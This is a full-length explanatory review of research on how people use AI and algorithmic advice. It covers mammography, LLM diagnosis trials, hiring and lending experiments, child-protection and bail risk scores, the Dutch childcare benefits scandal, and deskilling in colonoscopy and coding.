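Whether the gains from AI advice outweigh the losses depends on how often the AI is wrong. Taib and colleagues chose their cases so that the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, or 35%. Suppose readers always lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on the cancers an AI misses. If the AI misses 35 of every 100 cancers, readers find about 11 fewer of those 35 and need a gain of 17 points on the other 65 to compensate. If it misses only 10, readers find about three fewer and need a gain of 4 points on the other 90.

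A similar calculation applies to the radiologists who saw wrong BI-RADS suggestions. The table's figures depend on the assumption that their accuracy after a right suggestion and their accuracy after a wrong one each stay the same, however often the suggestions are wrong.

| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Inexperienced radiologists, ratings correct | Very experienced radiologists, ratings correct |
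|---|---|---|
| 30% (as in the experiment) | 62% | 71% |
| 10% | 74% | 79% |
| 2% | 79% | 82% |

At 2%, the inexperienced group would lose only about one correct rating in a hundred by following wrong suggestions. The experiment shows that radiologists can be misled, but it gives little evidence of how much harm this does in an ordinary clinic.

The assumption behind the table is also doubtful. A radiologist who disagrees with a system several times in an hour may start to distrust it and check its advice more carefully than usual. After months of nearly perfect advice, the same radiologist might check much less. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to good advice may not notice when a software update makes it worse. High error rates in experiments therefore exaggerate the total harm, but they may understate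 the chance that a reader will miss any one error.

Researchers could measure this by hiding a few known errors among many ordinary cases. But if the errors were in 2% of cases, a radiologist would have to read 600 mammograms to see 12 wrong suggestions, the number that Dratsch and colleagues included in 40. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to use high error rates, and the rarest errors are the hardest to study.

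### LLMs and diagnosis

The first well-known trial of LLM help with diagnosis found almost no benefit. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference tools, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis, and sensible next steps.

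Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a margin of error from 4 points worse to 8 points better. When the researchers entered the cases into GPT-4 themselves, its median score was 92%.

The trial doesn't establish that doctors severely under-relied on GPT-4 by ignoring its better answers, although the results look that way. The researchers had refined the wording of their request to GPT-4 over several attempts, whereas most of the doctors had used such a model less than once a month or never. Some may therefore never have received the answer that scored 92%. Missing answers also earned no points, and a doctor with ten minutes per case may leave out evidence that seems obvious, while a model can fill in every box in seconds. The model's lead may therefore partly reflect more complete answers.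 The lead is also imprecise because it rests on only three runs on six cases. It was estimated at 16 points over doctors without GPT-4, with a margin of error from 2 to 30.

Later trials have found larger gains. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use LLMs took a similar test of up to six cases in 75 minutes.

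| | US trial | Pakistan trial |
|---|---|---|
| Score without an LLM | 74% | 42.6% |
| Score with an LLM | 76% | 71.4% |
| Adjusted gain from access | 2 points | 27.5 points |
| Lead of the LLM alone over doctors without it | 16 points | About 39 points |

In the US trial, access to the LLM closed about an eighth of the gap between unaided doctors and the model alone. In Pakistan, it closed about 70%. Training may explain the difference, but the Pakistani trial didn't test the effect of training because both groups had received it. The Pakistani doctors also started from a much lower score, which left more room for improvement and perhaps made the model's advantage more obvious to them.

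Doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial scored 73.3% when half of the advice contained seeded serious errors, well above the 42.6% scored by doctors without an LLM in the other trial. This is only a hint that doctors may sometimes do better with unreliable advice than with none, because the two trials used different doctors and may have used different cases.

The simulated Spanish consultations also showed a benefit. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Their first diagnosis was also correct more often with the assistant, but this gain was smaller and could have been due to chance. The doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, which favoured the assistant. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes it. Cusacovich and colleagues also cite a randomised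 trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks.

The LLM did better alone than doctors with access to it in both the US and Pakistani trials. According to Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies of medical AI more broadly similarly found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform the AI alone. The models in these LLM trials are now old. If newer ones make fewer mistakes, doctors will get incorrect advice less often, but they will also lose more accuracy by rejecting correct advice.

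### Why image tasks show clearer gains

Sánchez suggests that the difference comes from how easily a doctor can check the advice. A doctor can look at a spot that a program has marked, but checking an LLM's diagnosis takes about as much thought as making one without it. If doctors can't tell which of the model's diagnoses are right, a more accurate model may help them very little. No trial has tested this explanation directly.

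The mammography experiments mostly fit this pattern. Readers dismissed some of the false alarms, which they could inspect, but missed more of the unmarked cancers, which they could find only by searching the whole image. The BI-RADS suggestions misled radiologists badly, but a suggested category, though it concerns an image, is also a conclusion.

Part of the contrast may come from the size of the trials. MASAI included 106,000 women, enough to detect a rise in sensitivity of less than 7 percentage points. The trial by Goh and colleagues had only 50 doctors, and its result is compatible with a gain of 8 points in the diagnostic score. Sensitivity and diagnostic score measure different things, but a trial this small could easily have missed a useful benefit.

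Unlike the LLMs in these diagnosis trials, the AI in MASAI also decided how many radiologists would read each mammogram. The reduction in workload came from this step, which did not depend on a radiologist accepting the AI's opinion. An LLM that only offers a second opinion can have an effect only if the doctor accepts that opinion.

The difference between reading images and making a diagnosis seems less sharp now than when the US trial was the main evidence. Sánchez calls that trial the only randomised one on open-ended diagnosis, but the review excluded preprints, and the Pakistani and Spanish results point to real gains. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports that AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection to about the level of breast specialists. So in both kinds of task, clinicians who perform worse without AI may gain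 the most from it, provided they can recognise enough of the good advice.

The larger remaining difference is that the image trials involved real patients. The US and Pakistani doctors worked from written cases that already contained the important facts. The Spanish doctors had to ask for those facts, which is closer to a normal appointment. But an LLM played each patient, and the doctors could not order scans or laboratory tests.

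## What happens in public agencies, hiring and courts

Recruiters and judges, unlike radiologists, seldom find out whether they were right about the people they rejected or jailed. They may also hold views about the group an applicant or defendant belongs to, and AI advice could correct or reinforce those views.

### Dutch decisions about teachers

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. Participants in three studies played members of a Dutch school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a personnel officer's written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting how well she would perform. The researchers told everyone that the scores were 95% accurate, but told some participants that an algorithm had produced them and the others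 that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose between following the score and following the evaluation.

| Study | Participants | Dismissed the lowest scorer, algorithm's score | Dismissed the lowest scorer, consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
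| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

In every study, more than three-quarters of participants instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. The citizens treated the algorithm and the consultants about equally, and the civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants. So none of the studies found automation bias in the sense of people deferring more to a machine than to a person.

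Every participant saw scores, so the studies can't measure the scores' influence exactly, but it was probably small. Among the citizens who saw an algorithm's scores, 11% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, and 9% dismissed the teacher who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. If the scores were 95% accurate, ignoring them was probably a mistake. But participants had to trust the researchers about that figure, while they could read the evaluations themselves.

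The second and third studies also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. The teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname for some participants and a common Moroccan one for others.

| Share who dismissed the lowest scorer | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% |
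| Citizens, consultants' score | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm's score | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants' score | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Overall, 12.3% of the citizens dismissed the lowest scorer when she had a Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective adherence occurs with both algorithmic and human advice, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. The overall difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in the predicted direction alone, and nearly all of it comes from participants who thought consultants had produced the scores. The gap between these participants and those who thought an algorithm had produced the scores could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that algorithms reduce selective adherence either.

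The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name. They answered a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority had used nationality to help decide whose childcare benefits to check. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made them alert to discrimination. The civil servants may also have wanted to look unprejudiced, because the panel that invited them had links to the government.

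### Hiring and lending professionals

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany who worked in personnel or banking. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

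About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "generic" system that used gender and nationality among its inputs and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" system that left both out. The researchers told the professionals which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

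The professionals followed the fair and generic systems equally often, but they hardly followed either. Even when a system graded one of two applicants far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The similar rates therefore do not show that they accepted discriminatory advice uncritically.

| | Loan repaid, per 100 points lent | Sums completed by the person hired |
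|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with the generic system | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Professionals with the fair system | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Following the generic system every time | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Following the fair system every time | 114.9 | 61.2 |

With or without AI, the professionals did about as well as they would have by choosing at random. The table probably exaggerates what they lost by ignoring the advice, because the researchers tested the systems on the same 528 applicants they had trained them on.

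Even this weak reliance had some effect on whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women and Germans. Both systems weakened the preference for women, and among male professionals the generic system turned it into a preference for men. The generic system also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians, so human review did not remove the system's bias. The fair system did not change the German professionals' own bias against Italians.

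*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, describes this behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow advice from an algorithm. The results show that the professionals relied too little on the algorithm's advice. But no group got the same advice from a person, so the professionals might have ignored a colleague just as often.

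The professionals' accounts did not reliably reflect what they did. Those who reported relying on the AI were no more likely than others to follow it, and they rated the generic system just as fair as the other one. Some told interviewers that they could judge individual cases better than an AI, especially qualities such as how someone came across in an interview.

### Résumés with nothing to choose between them

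*No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people followed AI much more closely. The 528 participants screened applicants for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. The researchers matched the main candidates' work histories for quality and signaled race through names and membership in ethnic associations. All the candidates were men.

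Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or when the AI recommended both groups equally. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time. They followed the AI's preference whether it matched common stereotypes or contradicted them, so this was not selective adherence. In some conditions, the AI was as biased as the real language models the researchers had measured. For example, it favoured white candidates in about 84% of its recommendations for high-status jobs with white and Black candidates. Experience of hiring or of using AI made no detectable difference. The recommendations sometimes influenced even participants who thought poorly of them.

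The equal résumés make this a good test of whether an AI's bias can pass to its users, but they also make it unusually easy to defer to the AI. If two candidates are equally good, following the AI doesn't leave the employer with a worse hire, and the participant has little else to base a choice on. Each choice can look reasonable even though the overall result is discrimination. With unequal résumés, participants would have had a reason to disagree with the AI, and it would probably have influenced them less.

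There is less evidence from actual hiring. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared lists of candidates on a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than lists from AI alone. Recruiters who deliberated more tended to produce fairer lists. This is encouraging for human review, though these recruiters may also differ from the others in other ways.

AI can also help employers by supplying new information. In two experiments in *Better Together* (2025), employers chose finalists using either reports from AI interviews or ordinary résumés. Finalists chosen with AI reports passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often. An interview gives information that a résumé doesn't, so a human interviewer's report might have helped too. Passing a final interview is also only a proxy for job performance.

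### A risk score in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a randomised trial in Colorado that provides some of the strongest evidence from a public agency. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a team of about five social workers usually discusses the report the next weekday morning. The team has only minutes to decide whether to send an investigator, and sends one for about 30% of reports. An unnecessary visit can distress a family, and a missed case can leave a child with an abuser.

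The trial gave teams a score from 1 to 20 for how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years. The model was a form of logistic regression trained on about 500,000 past cases, and its AUC was 0.76. It relied mostly on the family's earlier contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. A score of 15 corresponded to a 14% chance of removal from the home, and a score of 20 to 48%.

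In a trial covering 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022, teams could see scores only for randomly selected households. They could ignore the score, but their notes show that they looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. Grimon and Mills then used statewide hospital records to compare what happened to the children.

| Hospital visits | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
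|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Avoidable emergency-room visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Maltreatment confirmed by a doctor | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

Injury admissions fell from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, which would be a large benefit. But the p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the score had no effect, was slightly above the usual limit of 0.05. All six measures fell, and an index combining them fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures before the trial, but not this way of combining them. The trial gives good reason to think the score helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. It found no clear change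 in how many children entered foster care or how often people reported them again.

### How the score helped without being followed

When teams had the scores, they investigated about as many children as before and hardly changed how often they investigated high scorers, but they seem to have chosen better which children to investigate. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had a score, compared with 6% when it didn't. Children the teams decided not to investigate also had somewhat fewer hospital visits for harm afterwards if the team had seen their scores.

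Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams from having to piece together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation. The teams' notes fit this account. When the score was available, teams more often mentioned custody, other children in the home, and whether something was new or had happened before. Nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where teams noted some uncertainty. But the score might also have worked simply by reminding teams to consider the family's history, whatever the number was.

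A team can also have good reason not to investigate a child with a high score. Investigators had already visited 30% of the children with the highest score during the previous year, so another visit might have added little. The model predicted removal from the home, but the team needed to know whether a visit would help. A child with no history might get a low score despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, but state law requires an investigation. An auditor who measured only how often teams followed the score would have missed the whole benefit.

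The score may also have reduced a racial disparity. Teams working without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores. The rates were about the same when teams had the score. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

Grimon and Mills estimate that teams using the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This comparison depends on simulations, because it would have been illegal to let the algorithm decide for any of the families. An earlier trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, which tested a similar tool, was too small to detect effects on children's health.

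### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority also used a risk model to select families for human review, but with disastrous results. The authority paid childcare benefits in advance and checked later whether parents were entitled to them. It chose which applications to examine using a model that learned from past cases and used nationality as one of its inputs. Staff reviewed the applications with high risk scores and could ask parents for more documents. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the staff did not learn why an application had scored high.

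A reviewer in that position knows that the family was flagged as suspicious but not whether the reason was an implausible number of childcare hours or a foreign passport. Only the childcare hours would justify a closer look. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report that the Dutch data protection authority found discrimination both in the automated selection and in the officials' own investigations, so human review did not correct the model's bias.

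Much of the financial harm came from what happened after an investigation began. The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), describes an all-or-nothing reading of the law. If parents lacked proof of payment for even a small part of their childcare costs, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading for years. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and many went into debt or bankruptcy. The authority also pursued parents in groups when it suspected their childcare agency of fraud, so the risk model did not select every victim.

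The same false flags would have done much less damage under a rule that reclaimed only the unproven part. If a family had received €10,000 and could not document €300 of its own contribution, it might have had to repay a few hundred euros under a proportionate rule, but under the actual rule it could have to repay all €10,000. A more accurate model would have flagged fewer innocent families, but the penalty would still have been unfair.

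Alon-Barkat and Busuioc see the scandal as an example of selective adherence, in which officials accepted high scores because the scores matched their prejudices. This explanation is plausible, but the published findings don't establish it. Testing it would require data on how officials treated similar families with and without a high score, and on whether they rejected the model's flags more often for Dutch families.

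Australia's Robodebt scheme, often mentioned alongside the Dutch case, used a fixed rule rather than a learned prediction. The rule spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight, and treated the difference as evidence of a debt. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits only in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. Anyone who read the rule could have seen this fault, which more training data would not have fixed.

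### How judges use risk scores

Judges are allowed to disregard a risk score, and they often do. In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

In 2011, Kentucky made pretrial risk assessment mandatory. A 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, as described by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, found that judges released more defendants at first, but the increase had almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to override a low score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white one. This looks like selective adherence, although defendants with similar scores may have differed in other ways the judges could see.

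A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the effect of showing a judge the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool. The judge saw the tool's report in a random half of cases and, in every case, chose between cash bail and release on a signed promise to return. Imai and colleagues, and later Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation about 70% of the time, and seeing the report did not significantly change how often the judge made mistakes. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge, so others might respond differently.

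A judge can agree with a tool in 70% of cases without following it in that many, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose a judge who has never seen the tool releases 75% of defendants without cash bail, and the tool recommends this for 75%. If their choices are independent, they will agree in 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 of cases, or about 63%. In practice, both would respond to things like a long criminal record, so they would probably agree more often than that even if the tool had no influence on the judge.

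Nobody knows how defendants who got cash bail would have behaved without it, but the random assignment still lets researchers measure how the tool changed the number of mistakes the judge made. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group, and that N of them in each would behave well if released without cash bail. The judge releases 600 of these N people without the tool and 620 with it. The number who needlessly face cash bail is then N − 600 without the tool and N − 620 with it, so the tool prevents 20 such mistakes whatever N is. Researchers can count the other kind of mistake, releasing someone who then misses court or offends, from the records.

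An unchanged error rate can be a reasonable result when the advice is poor. This tool alone made more mistakes than people deciding without it, so following it more closely could have made the decisions worse.

Judges in Virginia used risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent crimes. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the scores influenced sentences but did not detectably reduce imprisonment or reoffending. Judges often departed from the recommendations for young defendants. Youth raises the predicted risk of reoffending, but many judges treated it as a reason for leniency.

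Judges seem to vary a great deal in whether their overrides improve decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm. About 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random ones. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less strongly to striking events that had little bearing on risk.

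Human discretion did much worse here than in the child protection trial. The social workers in that trial knew about the new allegation, which was clearly important but not used by their model. They also had to reach a unanimous decision after discussion. A judge decides alone, and some of what a judge sees, such as a defendant's manner, may be mostly noise. These differences could explain the gap in results, but the studies also used different methods and measured different outcomes.

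### Why judges override when résumé screeners defer

Part of the explanation is probably that judges have more information. The résumé screeners had matched candidates and little reason to disagree with the AI, while a judge has a case file, hears from lawyers and sees the defendant. The school-board participants also had other evidence, and most of them overrode the score. So laboratories and courts differ less than they first seem to. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe experiments by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which ordinary people predicted reoffending and barely changed their answers after seeing an algorithm's prediction, even when they received feedback on its accuracy or were rewarded for being right.

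Experience with a system may also affect how much people defer to it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that pilots defer to automation because they have used reliable systems for years. Judges have had no comparable experience with risk scores, which do only moderately better than guessing.

Judges also have aims other than prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention deterrence and retribution, and Virginia judges' leniency towards young people suggests another. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence despite a high risk score may still agree that the risk is high.

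Some overrides are disagreements about the threshold. Suppose a tool recommends cash bail whenever the predicted risk is above 25%, while a judge thinks cash bail is justified only above 40%. The judge will override the recommendation for every defendant with a risk between 25% and 40%, even if they trust all of the tool's predictions. The résumé screeners had no such disagreement, because they had to choose three people whatever standard they preferred.

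Fear of blame could push judges in the other direction. If a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, newspapers may report the mistake, but nobody can prove that a particular jailed defendant would have been safe to release. A judge worried about blame would override recommendations to release more readily than recommendations to detain.

Court records usually show only the score and the decision, so researchers can't use them to distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could learn more by asking judges to write down their own estimate of each defendant's risk. If a judge and the tool both estimate the risk at 30% but the judge rejects the tool's recommendation, the disagreement must be about something other than the prediction.

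## What regular use does to unaided skill

Most of the studies described so far measured people's decisions while they had advice. Regular use may also change how well people work without advice. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

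Deskilling is the loss of unaided ability after regular use of an aid. One cause is lack of practice. A doctor who waits for a program to mark polyps spends less time searching for them. Another is lack of feedback, because a doctor who sees the mark first never finds out whether they would have noticed the polyp without it.

People may also make less effort when they are used to having help. Their results without the aid then get worse, although they still have the skill. A doctor who has stopped paying attention can start again without the retraining that a doctor who has lost the skill would need. A fall in performance doesn't by itself show whether someone has lost the skill or is making less effort.

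A trainee who has always had the aid may never acquire the skill, which Ke and colleagues (2026) call "never-skilling". This is harder to notice than losing a skill, because the trainee's performance never falls. To detect it, someone has to compare the trainee with people who learned without the aid.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced a program for marking possible polyps. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years' experience. As part of a randomised trial, the program came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

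The researchers compared roughly three months before the program was introduced with three months afterwards. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies with the program at each centre, to give the doctors time to get used to it. Their main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or a cancer.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found |
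|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts. These figures come from the study's published counts.

| Centre | Before AI arrived | After, with AI off |
|---|---|---|
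| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

The doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per colonoscopy in both periods. They found cancer in 6 of the unaided colonoscopies before AI arrived and 8 afterwards. Advanced adenomas and cancers are both rare in colonoscopies, so the study could easily have missed a real decline in detection.

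### What else could explain the fall

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, a few weeks after the AI arrived. The centres gave the freed appointments to people on their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

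The later patients were somewhat younger, and more of them were men. Age matters because the doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma without AI were still 31% lower in the later period. But they could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and they did not know why 37% of the patients were having a colonoscopy.

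The doctors may also have hurried because their workload was heavier. The study has no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument out. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that withdrawal time could have a large effect on detection. Zhou also notes that the paper doesn't make clear whether the later patients who had a colonoscopy without AI were chosen at random. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

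Rates fell the most at the two centres where they started highest, which could be regression to the mean. A centre with an unusually good three months will usually do less well in the next three. But this would explain the overall fall only if the four centres together had an unusually good autumn by chance.

The 25.3% rate with AI is also surprisingly low. In an earlier trial, the same program raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken these doctors from 28.4% to about 34%. Their own searching may have worsened so much that the program could not make up for it. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would make both later rates low even if no doctor had lost any skill. A comparison with Polish centres that never received AI would have helped settle this, because the suspension would have affected them too.

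If AI did cause the fall, Budzyń and colleagues suspect it did so by making the doctors less motivated and less focused. They cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. The doctors in their own study had probably not forgotten how to find polyps. They had decades of experience, the change took only about three months, and they were still doing almost half of their colonoscopies without AI.

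### The published letters

In their journal letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable interpretation, which they call "skill reallocation". Once a program reliably spots polyps, doctors may spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues think this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the program is unavailable or wrong.

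The study gives this idea little support, because doctors using AI found adenomas no more often than they had before AI was introduced. But the detection rate doesn't show whether they had become better at judging the growths they found.

In a separate letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov noted that the study's detection rate did not count sessile serrated lesions, growths that can also lead to cancer and look quite different from ordinary adenomas. Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori replied that deskilling might be worse for these lesions because finding them takes more mental effort. They described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

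### A possible flaw in earlier trials

Mori and the other researchers also think the result may cast doubt on earlier trials of AI in colonoscopy. AI appears to have raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3% within the later period, but to have lowered it compared with the 28.4% from before AI was introduced. Researchers can make only the first comparison if the doctors in their trial already use AI regularly, which is the problem Wang and Baiocchi raised about doctors who come to depend on advice.

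Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. They suggest that some of this gain may come from doctors doing worse without AI than they used to. In their reply to the letters, they add that many observational studies have found no gain. This could have other causes, such as doctors in ordinary practice ignoring the AI's marks. Zhou thinks the suggestion is hard to support until someone checks whether the doctors who worked without AI in each trial had used it before.

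### Later colonoscopy studies

The closest thing to a replication is a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

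| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first and last stages. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error for the odds of finding a polyp runs from 24% lower to 12% higher. A fall as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

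The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the two studies tested slightly different things. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from AI while they had it, so perhaps they never relied on it much. The inexperienced ones gained about 17 months of experience between the first and last stages, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

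A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one in this respect, because its doctors kept switching between rooms with and without AI. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues analysed 4,712 patients over three years and found no decline in unaided detection. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI was introduced got better at finding them unaided, while the others did not change. Three years of ordinary experience might explain the improvement. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the result but notes that the study took place at one hospital and that its team included developers of the AI.

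Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note that doctors in the Japanese study found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and they wonder whether AI draws attention to trivial growths. The study's researchers answer in *Reply to Henry and East* that doctors found only 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in unmeasured ways. They agree that nobody yet knows whether finding more adenomas with AI prevents cancer.

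Sánchez treats the Polish result as a signal that needs testing. The Norwegian and Japanese results make a lasting loss of skill look less likely, but they don't rule out that doctors search less carefully when a program they are used to is turned off.

### Learning with an LLM

The colonoscopy program predicts where polyps are, but the doctor still does the examination. An LLM can do a whole task, so a learner who uses one may get no practice. The next few experiments concern work generated by LLMs, and their results may not carry over to tools that produce only a flag or a risk score.

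Researchers at Anthropic asked 52 software engineers to complete a basic coding task with tools that were new to them. All could search the web and read instructions, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant. Lenharo reports that the engineers with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), they did not finish the task significantly faster than the engineers without AI.

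These engineers were learning something new, so they had not lost a skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) also reports that those who handed the work over to the AI learned less than those who stayed engaged with the work. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, so those who delegated may have been less interested in learning to begin with.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether people also give up more easily after using AI. In three experiments, they gave some people GPT-5 for a series of problems, then took it away without warning for the last three problems. They had given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. Everyone could skip problems without penalty.

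| Last three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 305 people | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions again, 585 people | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading, 168 people | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

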